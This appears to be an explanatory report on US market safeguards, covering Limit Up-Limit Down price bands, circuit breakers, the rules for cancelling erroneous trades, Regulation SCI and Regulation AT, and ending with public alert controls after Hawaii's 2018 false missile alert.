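A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $50 has price bands at $47.50 and $52.50. If a faulty algorithm starts selling and uses up every bid down to $47.50, it can offer more shares at that price but no lower. The processor marks the remaining bids, all below the band, as non-executable. The stock is now in a limit state. The reference price freezes, and for 15 seconds anyone who thinks the stock is cheap can buy at $47.50. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the seller withdraws them, ordinary trading resumes.

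If neither happens, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause at every venue. It then reopens trading with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and sets one price for all of them. If the auction price is $46, the new bands are $43.70 and $48.30. The auction can set a price outside the old bands, so a company with bad news can still lose a third of its value in a morning, though the pauses slow the fall.

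In the Flash Crash, some shares worth about $40 traded at one cent. With a reference price of $40, the lower band is $38, so a one-cent bid is non-executable and the trade cannot happen. Nor could the price slide there quickly. Even if every trade took place at the lower band and the reference price fell by the full 5% every 30 seconds, the band would need 162 cuts to reach a cent:

$40 × 0.95¹⁶² ≈ $0.01

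That would take about 80 minutes. An auction can move the price faster, but only after everyone has had five minutes to enter a bid.

A stock is in a straddle state when its best bid is below the lower band while its best offer is inside the bands, or when its best offer is above the upper band while its best bid is inside. Nobody can trade against the quote outside the bands, and the state has no time limit, though the listing exchange may pause trading to end it. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a study by SEC staff, found no sign that any exchange had used this power, although more than 4,000 straddle states in Tier 2 stocks had lasted over half an hour.

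### The circuit breakers that came before

Single-stock circuit breakers began in June 2010 with a 10% threshold for stocks in the S&P 500. They expanded to the Russell 1000 that September and to the remaining stocks by June 2011. Because they reacted to trades, they could act only after a bad trade had happened, and a single mistaken trade could halt a sound stock. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) reacts to quotes, so it can block the first bad trade.

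The old circuit breakers also worked only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. Knight's router began its runaway trading at the 9:30 opening, so the breakers were off for the first 15 of its 45 minutes.

An even older New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) mechanism shows why a pause has to apply on every trading venue. From 2006, the exchange switched a stock from electronic to manual trading when its price moved too far. Other venues kept trading the stock, so its price could differ between venues.

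Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares at once. Under the rules in force since April 2013, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. The previous thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and they never caused a halt. The only market-wide halt before 2020 came on 27 October 1997, under an older version of the rules that measured the Dow's fall in points. In the Flash Crash the Dow fell about 9%, too little to trigger a halt. The present rules would have stopped trading that afternoon, because the S&P 500 fell more than 7%.

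The 7% breaker first tripped in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, halting trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. On the first three days, trading stopped within minutes of the opening. The index never reached the 13% threshold, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. Investors were reacting to news, which a pause could not change. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the exchanges were assessing their own mechanism, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

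These breakers are too coarse to catch most single errors. Citigroup's mistaken basket order in 2022 moved an index of European shares by just over 4%, too little to trip a 7% threshold.

### Pauses before and after LULD

Moise and Flaherty compared several periods under different rules. The most useful comparison is of December 2012 to April 2013, under the old single-stock breakers, with May to August 2014, when LULD covered every stock all day. They used exchanges' records of pauses and limit states and a public database of trades and quotes.

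The average number of pauses per day fell from 0.44 to 0.21 in Tier 1 and rose from 0.49 to 29.19 in Tier 2. Both changes were statistically significant.

The way the rules worked early in the day probably explains part of the increase in Tier 2 pauses. About 24% of those pauses came in the first 15 minutes, when the old breakers did not operate. Another 36% came in the next five minutes. Under the rules at that time, the bands were twice as wide until 9:45 and then halved at once, so a stock could reach the edge of its band without its price moving. Some reference prices were also poor. If a stock had no opening trade, the processor used the midpoint between the best bid and offer, which in a thinly traded stock could be far from any price a buyer would pay. Moise and Flaherty doubted that these factors explained everything, because some of the difference between the tiers persisted later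 in the day.

The limit state prevented many trading pauses. More than 90% of limit states ended within five seconds, and only 0.2% of those in Tier 2 lasted the full 15 seconds.

The study also found that after 87% of Tier 1 pauses in 2014, the stock returned close to its earlier price within a minute of reopening. The other 13% followed periods of very low trading. In Tier 2, the price reversed after 46% of pauses and kept moving in the same direction after only 1%, while the other 53% followed low trading. Moise and Flaherty took this as evidence that many pauses came from a temporary shortage of orders rather than a change in the stock's value.

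The study's test for a reversal was loose, however. It counted any Tier 1 price within 5% of the last sale before the pause. That last sale may already have been at the edge of the band, so a stock that fell to its limit and stayed there could count as having recovered. Even a true reversal could mean either that the pause was unnecessary or that it gave buyers the time they needed. The study had no comparison group of similar stocks that weren't paused.

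The most disappointing result was that cancelled trades, which Moise and Flaherty used as a stand-in for erroneous ones, were no less common under LULD than under the old breakers. This is partly because LULD permits some trades that exchanges treated as errors at the time. For a stock above $50, exchanges could cancel a trade 3% from the reference price, while the Tier 1 band allowed 5%. The database also included trades cancelled for other reasons. So the count is weak evidence of whether LULD stops the worst errors, such as one-cent trades, which it was meant to prevent.

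### The mass halts of 24 August 2015

LULD had its first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. The S&P 500 fell about 5% in the opening minutes, which was too little to trip the market-wide breaker. LULD paused trading in individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times.

An SEC order later found that 999 of the pauses, or 78%, were in securities listed on NYSE Arca, the main exchange for exchange-traded funds. Of those, 697 were in securities that had already paused and reopened that day. Arca put collars on its reopening auctions, which limited how far the auction price could move. When there were far more sellers than buyers, the collars kept the price from falling far enough to attract buyers. The security might then reopen at a price that was still too high, fall to its new lower band and pause again. Arca's rulebook described collars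 for opening and closing auctions but not for reopening auctions, and the SEC found that the exchange had broken the law by using them there.

Pauses can also spread from one security to another. Dealers price a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, so they cannot price it with confidence when some of those shares have stopped trading. Jiang and colleagues, whose work Moise and Flaherty review, had already found in 2009 that a pause in one stock was associated with wider gaps between bids and offers in related stocks. On 24 August hundreds of securities paused within a short time, and each pause made other securities harder to price.

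The exchanges then changed the plan twice. An amendment approved in April 2016 made the previous day's close, rather than the midpoint of the opening quotes, the reference price for stocks without an opening trade. Another, approved in January 2017, requires other venues to wait for the listing exchange's reopening auction before they resume trading. Previously they could resume ten minutes after a pause began, even if the auction had not taken place. The exchanges also agreed to widen the auction collars each time they extend a pause, so that the price can eventually reach a level at which people will trade.

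The SEC made Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) permanent on 11 April 2019, almost seven years after approving it as a pilot. The bands are no longer twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, so they no longer halve at 9:45.

The operators' figures for 2025 suggest that many of the early limit states came from bad reference prices and awkward band changes. Moise and Flaherty counted about 960,000 limit states, nearly all in less than four months of 2014, while the LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 in all of 2025. Pauses did not fall in the same way. There were 10,763 in 2025, about 43 a day and 22.5% more than in 2024. The roughly 1,000 large companies in Tier 1 together had only one pause every two or three days. About 65% of all pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more.

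In that last group, the average number of pauses rose by about a quarter. The committee's measure of quote volatility does not fully explain the increase, since its mean fell 1% for Tier 2 company shares and its median rose 11%. The committee, made up of the exchanges and FINRA, saw no need to adjust the bands. Its report offers limited support for that conclusion because it counts pauses and limit states but does not estimate how many pauses prevented a bad trade.

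### Selling early to beat the halt

Many economists think that halts can cause the panic they are supposed to calm. A trader who wants to sell and sees the price approaching the threshold for a halt has reason to sell at once, because trading may stop before a later order is filled. If enough traders do this, their sales push the price to the threshold and trigger the halt, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

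Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing extended it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a mathematical model of a market that closes after prices fall by a set amount. In their model, the breaker's existence alone makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold, even when they are still some way from it.

Direct evidence is scarce because market-wide halts are rare. Goldstein and Kavajecz, whose study of the 1997 halt is included in Moise and Flaherty's review of the research, found that people traded faster as the halt became more likely. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman saw people hurry their trades in a laboratory market with a circuit breaker, though prices still came to reflect the available information.

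In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that night, after four days of trading. The two thresholds were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell immediately.

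Some evidence also supports halts. Corwin and Lipson (2000) found that traders used pauses in single stocks as intended, to cancel outdated orders and enter new ones. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) studied US markets from 2009 to 2012 and found that the single-stock breakers reduced extreme price moves but also made prices slower to reflect information. Studies of daily price limits abroad are less favourable. Kim and Rhee (1997) found that Tokyo's limits did not reduce volatility and just moved trading to the next day.

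The Tokyo result is a poor guide to LULD, however. Tokyo's limits were fixed for the day, so a trader who missed the chance to sell could be stuck until the next morning. LULD's bands move with the price, and a trader caught by a pause normally waits five minutes, so there is much less reason to rush. Most limit states in 2014 also ended quickly, which looks more like a brief shortage of buyers than a rush to sell. But the price reversals after pauses are consistent with both explanations, because a price that anxious sellers have pushed down to the band should also recover once they finish selling.

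The magnet effect is probably a real danger for market-wide halts with fixed, well-known thresholds and long closures, and a small one for LULD. The danger is smaller still when a malfunction causes the selling. Knight's router did not take circuit breakers into account, so it could not have sped up its orders to get ahead of a halt, although the people trading against it might have.

Draus and van Achter (2016) point out that even if nobody rushes, a circuit breaker that reacts only to price stops sellers who urgently need cash as well as mistaken ones, because price alone does not distinguish them.

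### Wrong price bands, 3 June 2024

On 3 June 2024 LULD itself caused a false crash. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), whose data processor calculates the price bands for stocks listed on the NYSE, was installing new software. *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) reported that the software affected which opening prices appeared on the public feed. From 9:30 a.m. the processor published wrong bands for some stocks, and trading pauses began shortly before 9:45.

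Joe Saluzzi, a co-founder of the broker Themis Trading, explained the likely sequence in Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024). When the false bands arrived on the data feed, they were so far from the real prices that customers' orders fell outside the permitted range. Brokers cancelled those orders, which emptied the order books. Trading continued because a stock pauses only after 15 seconds at the edge of its band, and the edge was now in the wrong place.

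Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares had been trading at about $622,000 when, at about 9:50, roughly a dozen trades went through at $185.10. Shares in NuScale Power, a nuclear energy company, also traded about 99% below their previous price. LULD is meant to prevent such trades, but it failed to do so because venues check prices against the published bands, which were wrong.

Comparing each new band with the previous one could have caught this. Under LULD's formula, the reference price of a stock like Berkshire can fall by at most 10% at a time in continuous trading, with at least 30 seconds between changes. A band 99% below the last one cannot be correct unless an auction has just reset the price. The processor could block such a band from publication, and venues could reject it.

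The CTA fixed the fault by switching to its backup data centre, which was still running the previous version of the software. The bands were correct again by 10:27. The Stack (2024) reported that the CTA then reinstalled the old version in its main centre for the next day. Reverting was safe because the old software worked and the CTA had kept a complete copy running, whereas at Knight the old code was the problem. But the switch exposed another software defect at a different exchange, IEX. The NYSE put the number of halted stocks at up to 40, while FTF News quoted a notice listing 49 that might have been affected.

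#### The second error in Berkshire's shares

Berkshire's shares stayed halted for nearly two hours, which made matters worse. Milan Galik, chief executive of the broker Interactive Brokers, described what happened in a letter to the SEC, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*. The NYSE did not cancel the $185 trades until nearly 4 p.m., so the public feed still showed about $185 as the latest price. Many small investors thought they had found a bargain and entered orders to buy at whatever price was available when trading resumed.

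The stock reopened at 11:35:54 at $648,000, 4% above its price before the fault. Over the next 98 seconds it climbed to $741,971, and some investors who had hoped to pay $185 bought at that peak. It then dropped by more than $100,000 in a few seconds and ended the day at $631,110.

The bands were correct by then, but the whole climb stayed within them. Berkshire was a Tier 2 stock with a 10% band, so its first upper limit after reopening was $712,800. The reference price is a five-minute average, which right after a reopening includes only the trades since the auction, so it closely follows a rising price. A trade at $741,971 was allowed once the reference price reached about $674,500, only 4% above the reopening price.

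Exchanges refused to cancel the expensive trades because their rules did not let them review trades inside the bands. Galik estimated that traders, brokers and the NYSE lost tens of millions of dollars in total. The letter proposed a tighter limit on shares priced above $10,000, set at the lower of 5% and $25,000. It also proposed that the reference price include the last orderly price before a technical halt, with a weight that would fade over five to ten minutes.

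Interactive Brokers had a stake because it had asked the exchanges to cancel its clients' trades, but the second proposal is a good one for any stock. A $25,000 limit would have put the first upper band at $673,000, and an average that still included the $622,000 price would have risen more slowly. The exchanges made no substantive changes to LULD in 2025, and the 10% band still applies to every Tier 2 stock above $3.

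A pause helps only if people use the time to learn something true. In the Flash Crash, the five-second pause in futures trading gave traders a chance to notice that the price was too low. During the pause in Berkshire's shares, by contrast, investors saw a false price for almost two hours.

Bad inputs had already disrupted LULD in January 2023, when the NYSE failed to run opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The SEC noted that a stock's first trade on its listing exchange sets the reference price for its bands. LULD calculated the bands correctly, but from poor opening prices. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure*, 84 stocks, including McDonald's and Walmart, soon hit their bands and paused.

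### Price bands for overnight trading

US exchanges are now open 23 hours a day, five days a week, but the ordinary Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) price bands cover only six and a half of those hours. On 5 August 2026, the SEC approved simpler price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026).

The overnight bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and its last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $54, its overnight range is $40 to $64.80. The bands stay fixed all night. If the price reaches a band, trading continues inside the range with no automatic pause. The listing exchange may halt the stock if the band seems to be preventing it from trading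 at a fair price, and the stock then stays halted until the overnight session ends.

Each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1. This makes the protection weak for cheap stocks. A $5 stock can trade anywhere from $2 to $8. For a $2 stock, the lower band is below zero, so the formula doesn't prevent a one-cent trade.

Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), filed on behalf of all the exchanges, acknowledges that the bands might keep some prices from adjusting to news. The exchanges judged this acceptable in return for protection when few people are trading. They chose 20% because private overnight venues already used it. The listing exchanges calculate the overnight bands because the data processors were busy with several other software updates. After June 2024 that seems prudent,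 but the bands are fixed, so if an exchange publishes a wrong one, the next average will not correct it and it will stand until somebody notices.

Overnight trading began on schedule at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026. Randall (2026) confirmed the opening the next day in *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*. The price bands were due to start at the same time. According to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026), the NYSE's chief product officer had said two days earlier that the session would have 20% limits, so the bands probably took effect. But the exchanges had told the SEC that trading could open without them, and Randall does not mention them, so the opening alone does not confirm that they did.

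Small errors can move prices further at night. Randall cites figures showing that the gap between bids and offers in S&P 500 stocks is about 3.1 times as wide overnight as during the day, and overnight trading was still less than 1% of total volume in August. The exchanges accept only limit orders overnight, which set the worst price a trader will take. This rules out the sell-at-any-price orders that were filled at one cent in the Flash Crash, but a trader or program can still enter the wrong limit.

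The exchanges plan to replace the fixed bands with bands that move during the night, as the daytime ones do. They will base the design on data from the first months of trading. The first quarterly report to cover a full quarter of overnight sessions will be for January to March 2027. There are still no LULD bands from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. Companies publish much of their news in those hours, and the exchanges left the early morning without bands so that prices could respond to it.

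## Cancelling erroneous trades and controlling exchanges' software changes

Price bands stop a bad trade before it happens. Once a bad trade has gone through, the remaining remedy is for the exchange to cancel it under its rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning trades at prices so far from the market that somebody must have made a mistake. These rules give little help to a firm that trades by mistake at ordinary prices, and they have become even narrower since 2010.

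### Who may ask, and how far off the price must be

An exchange member that took part in a trade can ask the exchange to review it, while an ordinary investor has to go through a broker. An exchange officer can also start a review without a request. Exchanges once applied different standards, so whether a trade was cancelled could depend on where it took place. The SEC approved the first consistent standard in October 2009, Hedgeweek reported. Under that standard, a member had 30 minutes from the trade to ask for a review, and the exchange generally had another 30 to decide. The deadlines are short because the other side may resell the shares within seconds, and every later trade then depends on the first.

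The exchange compares the trade with a reference price, usually the last sale on any venue. Under the 2009 rules, it could cancel a trade that was at least 10% away from that price for stocks up to $25, 5% for stocks up to $50 and 3% for more expensive stocks. These figures were minimums, and exchanges could choose a higher threshold after the event. On 6 May 2010 they chose 60%. Traders could not predict that figure, and while they waited for it they did not know which of their trades would stand. The exchange BATS later told the SEC that choosing the percentage had caused the delay.

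In September 2010 the SEC (2010) approved new rules that removed most of this discretion:

| Type of event | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far from the reference price | Reference price |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit breaker pauses the stock | 10%, 5% or 3%, depending on the stock's price | The price that set off the pause |
| 20 or more stocks, no pause | 30% | Prices at a moment the exchanges choose together |
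| 5 to 19 stocks, no pause | 10% | Usually the last sale |
| Fewer than 5 stocks, no pause | 10%, 5% or 3%, with some discretion | Usually the last sale |

For the first three types, exchanges review the trades without waiting for a request, and they generally must act within 30 minutes of detecting the error.

One of the nine comment letters pointed out a weakness in the first row. Suppose a $40 stock falls 10%, to $36, and triggers a pause. A few more trades may execute before every venue stops trading, and exchanges cancel those only if they are at least 5% below $36. A sale at $34.50 therefore stands, although it is nearly 14% below the original $40.

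In four letters, commenters asked exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. If a trader buys shares and hedges them by selling futures, cancelling the purchase leaves the trader with only the futures, possibly in the middle of a crash. That is a serious objection, but correcting the price would leave a buyer who bid one cent owning shares at $40, a price the buyer never agreed to pay. The SEC approved the thresholds as a first step and left larger alternatives for later, including limit up-limit down, which a commenter predicted would almost eliminate erroneous trades.

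### Three hundred securities in 2010, six in 2012

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to an SEC preliminary report cited in PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010). Exchange-traded funds made up the largest share. The final report by SEC and CFTC staff found that over 300 securities had traded at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier.

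Knight's failure led to far fewer cancellations. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 148 stocks (the SEC later counted 154) and cancelled some trades in six of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. The six included Wizzard, China Cord Blood and E-House Holdings, the Daily Maverick reported.

The thresholds explain most of the difference. Knight's error affected more than 20 stocks, so outside the circuit breakers a trade had to be at least 30% away from the reference price to qualify for cancellation. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which suggests that the great majority of its trades were far below that threshold. If the router had malfunctioned in 15 stocks, the threshold would have been 10%. There are reasons to give a wider error less relief, though it seems perverse.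 When many stocks move together, the cause may be real news, and mass cancellation breaks more hedges.

Knight's software failure was not grounds for an exception either. The 2010 rules let exchanges depart from the thresholds after some system malfunctions, but only malfunctions of an exchange's own systems.

Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, defended the outcome within days, saying in a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012) that clear rules on which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty. Knight's counterparties had traded at publicly quoted prices and could not have known that its router was malfunctioning. If regulators cancelled trades to rescue a firm from an enormous loss, traders would have to guess during the next large error whether their own trades would stand. Some would stop trading, just when the market needed buyers. A firm that expected a rescue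 would also have less reason to pay for good controls.

The case for leniency is that the loss nearly destroyed Knight and was partly a windfall for people who had done nothing to earn it. I don't think these reasons outweigh the damage from leaving every trade open to cancellation.

 Knight's managers had to find a buyer for the positions and new capital for the firm.

### Trades inside the price bands now stand

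The 2010 rules began as a trial that was due to end that December but lasted 12 years. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) made them permanent from 1 October 2022. Under the order, a trade inside the LULD bands during regular hours now stands, even if it was a mistake. The exchange argued that the bands already prevent most clearly erroneous trades and that traders want to know at once that a trade is final.

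Three kinds of trade remain open to review:

- trades in securities without bands, such as warrants, and trades such as opening auctions that the bands do not normally cover
- trades that an exchange's technical fault let through outside the bands or after a halt
- trades that followed a wrong reference price, if the stock was newly listed, had just gone through a change such as a split, or had reopened from a pause without an auction

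The last exception exists because a bad first trade in a new stock sets the price bands around the wrong price, which keeps later trades near it. The exception is narrow and did not help the investors who overpaid for Berkshire Hathaway shares in June 2024 after the stock reopened. Exchanges still use the percentage thresholds before 9:30 a.m. and after 4 p.m.

Exchanges now mostly prevent badly mispriced trades instead of cancelling them afterward. If Knight's failure happened today, the price bands would keep its trades closer to the market price, but exchanges would probably cancel even fewer of them.

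### What Regulation SCI requires of exchanges

An exchange's members cannot protect themselves against its faults as they can against their own. When Nasdaq's systems mishandled Facebook's first day of trading in May 2012, UBS reported a loss of $356 million. Nasdaq set up a $62 million programme to compensate members. Knight also claimed losses of $30 million to $35 million, less than three months before its own router failed.

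At the time, the SEC supervised exchanges' technology through a voluntary programme that dated from 1989. Congress's audit office had recommended in 2004 that the SEC make the programme compulsory, after finding that some participants had not acted on SEC staff's advice. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), known as Regulation SCI, made it compulsory.

Two failures in 2013 strengthened the case. On 22 August Nasdaq halted trading in all its listed stocks for more than three hours because message traffic 26 times heavier than usual had overwhelmed the processor that publishes their prices. A software flaw then blocked the switch to the backup. On 16 September a limited rollout of new software at the options market's data processor stopped options trading for about 20 minutes. A staged release gives little protection when the whole market depends on the one system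 being updated.

Regulation SCI applies to stock and options exchanges, FINRA, clearing agencies (which settle trades) and the processors that publish market-wide prices. It also covers alternative trading systems, which are private venues, once their share of trading passes a set threshold, such as 1% of the dollar volume in all listed shares in at least four of the previous six months. The SEC estimated in its original proposal that the rule would cover 44 organisations.

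The rule's text in the eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014), the government's online code of regulations, sets these main duties:

| Area | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Software changes | Test every change before using it, keep internal controls over changes, and report material changes to the SEC each quarter |
| Capacity | Estimate future needs and run periodic stress tests |
| Incidents | Start fixing the problem, notify the SEC immediately, send a written notice within 24 hours and promptly tell affected members |
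| Recovery | Keep distant backups, and plan to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and trading by the next business day |
| Review | Have objective, qualified staff review the systems every year and report to the board and the SEC |

Key members must also take part in a test of the backup plans at least once a year. Their participation matters because a working backup is useless if brokers cannot connect to it.

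The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when a responsible manager has a "reasonable basis" to conclude that something has gone wrong. Slow escalation by staff therefore also delays the deadline, so the rule requires written escalation procedures. Incidents with little or no impact need no immediate notice, but the organisation records them and reports those that are disruptions or intrusions in a quarterly summary.

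The rule requires organisations to test software changes but leaves the method largely to them. It does not require staged releases, a check by a second person or a tested way to restore the old version. Each organisation writes its own definition of a "material" change and reports changes to the SEC, which does not approve them individually. An organisation's procedures are acceptable if they follow a recognised industry standard.

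In June 2024, a processor covered by Regulation SCI produced faulty price bands despite the testing duty, and switching to the backup ended them. One case proves little, but recovery is easier to require than prevention, because a backup can work against a fault that no tester thought of.

### Why brokers stayed outside

Knight's failure was one of the events that prompted Regulation SCI, according to Mondaq, yet the rule does not cover brokers. The law firm Akin Gump considered this exclusion perhaps the rule's most controversial feature. SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI* records that, at the meeting where the SEC adopted the rule, commissioners Aguilar and Stein wanted more work on brokers that run their own trading platforms and algorithms, while commissioners Gallagher and Piwowar valued a rule that avoided unnecessary cost.

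There is a reasonable argument for excluding brokers. The strictest parts of Regulation SCI protect systems that have few or no substitutes, such as the processor that failed in August 2013, while a broker usually has competitors. On the day of its failure, Knight told customers to send their orders elsewhere, and the S&P 500 closed only 0.3% lower. Brokers were also already subject to the market access rule.

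But that argument is about a broker that stops handling orders, whereas Knight's router sent orders it should not have. Customers' ability to leave Knight did not protect the stocks it was trading. The duty to test changes and control their installation would have applied directly to the server that Knight's technician missed. The market access rule covers this only in general terms.

The SEC's 2023 proposal *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* would have extended the rule to more of the market's key firms, including brokers that held at least 5% of the industry's total assets or handled at least 10% of average daily dollar volume in a major market such as listed shares. Knight, with about a tenth of share trading, would have been close to the second threshold. A smaller broker with equally bad software would not have been covered, although the damage a malfunctioning order router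 can do depends less on the firm's usual market share than on the limits on its orders.

The SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others in its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), dated 12 June 2025. The others included a cybersecurity rule that would also have applied to brokers. The notice gives no reason beyond the SEC's decision not to issue final rules, and the SEC would have to issue a new proposal to try again. It doesn't seem likely to do so soon. Securities Law Blog's *The SEC’S 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes 36 items at the proposal stage, many of them meant to reduce firms' compliance costs, and mentions no plan to extend Regulation SCI.

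### Futures: detailed rules give way to principles

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), the kind of rule for trading firms that the SEC had left out, to cover futures. Firms that traded by algorithm would have had to cap the size, price and frequency of their orders, keep a kill switch and test code changes away from the live market. Some firms that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

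Supporters argued that one firm's faulty algorithm can disrupt the market for everyone, and that many firms, but not all, followed good practice. Trading firms replied that they already had most of these controls. They objected to paying for overlapping checks at the trader, the clearing firm and the exchange, and warned that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date.

The most heated dispute was over source code. The proposal would have required firms to keep a repository of their code, with a history of changes, and to open it to the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena, on the same terms as ordinary business records. The CFTC argued that investigators might need the code to reconstruct a disruption. Trading firms considered the code their most valuable secret. Commissioner Giancarlo, the proposal's leading opponent at the agency, argued that owners would lose the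 chance to challenge a demand before handing anything over, and doubted that the government could keep the code safe from hackers.

A revised version in November 2016 required either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners. It also removed one of the three layers of checks and limited the rule to larger traders. Giancarlo still objected, because a special call gave the owner no court hearing beforehand.

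The CFTC and the firms both had a point, but they were arguing more about access to the code than about record-keeping. After a failure like Knight's, investigators need to know which version of the code was running on which server. Requiring firms to keep that history, and requiring a subpoena to read the code itself, would have given the CFTC most of what it needed and addressed much of the firms' objection.

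The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and replaced it that December with three broad principles that apply to exchanges, not trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. It must run its own checks on every electronic order before the order can trade, and it must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The agency's majority argued that exchanges know their markets best and can update their controls as technology changes. Critics answered that the principles were vague and required little that exchanges were not already doing.

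The second principle adds a check at the exchange, after all of the trader's own systems. The exchange cannot tell whether an order matches what the customer wanted, so it can only block orders that look wrong in themselves or arrive too fast. The principles also let each exchange decide whether trading firms must test new code. An exchange that demands a lot of testing may lose business to one that does not.

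## Deciding who may send a public alert and what must be checked first

Unlike some bad trades, which exchanges can cancel, an alert can't be undone once people have read it, so the most useful checks are the ones an agency must pass before sending it. US law regulates the companies that carry alerts more closely than the agencies that write them, and the reforms after Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 only partly changed this.

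### How an alert reaches the public

President George W. Bush ordered the government to build IPAWS in 2006, after officials had struggled to warn people about Hurricane Katrina. Before that, officials had to send a separate message through each channel. With IPAWS, they can send one message to radio, television, mobile phones, weather radio and internet services at the same time, so a mistaken alert can also reach all of them at once.

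According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026), a state, local or tribal agency applies to FEMA for permission to send public alerts. If FEMA accepts the application, the two sign an agreement that makes the agency an alert originator. The agency buys alerting software from a private supplier, and an officer uses it to write a message and choose the area and channels. Before passing the message on, IPAWS checks that the sender is authorised and that the message follows the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format that all the connected systems can read.

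Radio and television stations must broadcast a president's alert over EAS, but they carry state and local alerts voluntarily. Mobile carriers also join WEA voluntarily, and those that join must follow the FCC's rules. Their towers send the alert to every compatible phone in the chosen area. Phone owners don't have to sign up, and they can turn off local alerts but not national ones.

| Step | Who does it | Who has power over it |
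|---|---|---|
| Admitting an originator | FEMA | FEMA, by signed agreement |
| Deciding to send an alert and writing it | State, local or tribal agency | The agency, within its agreement with FEMA |
| Supplying the alerting software | Private company | The agency as customer, and FEMA, which approves the software |
| Checking the sender and the format | IPAWS | FEMA |
| Broadcasting on radio and television | Stations and cable systems | FCC |
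| Sending to mobile phones | Carriers | FCC |

The FCC's *Amendment of Part 11 of the Commission's Rules* (2018) distinguishes authentication, which checks that an alert came from a trusted source, from validation, which checks that it is fit to pass on. Neither process checks whether the reported threat is real. Hawaii's false missile alert came from an authorised agency in the correct format, so nothing about it would have made IPAWS reject it.

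In practice, only an alert's originator checks whether it is true. FEMA could in theory confirm every alert before releasing it, but a federal employee would usually know less about a flooding river than the county's own staff, and asking them would take time. After Hawaii's false alert, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, concluded that FEMA has only limited responsibility for sending and cancelling state and local alerts, HSToday reported.

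### What the Hawaii inquiries found

Hawaii held two inquiries into the false alert, and the FCC held a third. The state's first inquiry blamed "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors", according to *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* by NPSTC, a federation of public-safety communications groups.

Hara (2018), in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, agreed with those findings after a review for the governor. The alerting software could not require a second person to log in and approve a missile alert. Some shifts at the state's warning centre required two people anyway and others did not, so whether one officer could alert the whole state depended on the shift.

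The agency had also started missile drills before it finished its missile plan, which lacked a procedure for announcing a false alarm. Its missile alert checklist did not include notifying the agency's press officer. The software contained no correction message, so staff had to set one up after the false alert went out. The agency's director knew about the mistake within two minutes, so a stored correction could have gone out about 35 minutes sooner.

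In its final report, quoted in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), the FCC concluded that neither the false alert nor the 38-minute delay in correcting it would have occurred if Hawaii had adopted "reasonable safeguards and protocols". Calls from the public overwhelmed the few staff at Hawaii's emergency management agency. The staff had access to services that give emergency workers' calls priority on busy networks, but none reported using them during the 38 minutes. The services were working that day, and other callers completed 19 calls with them.

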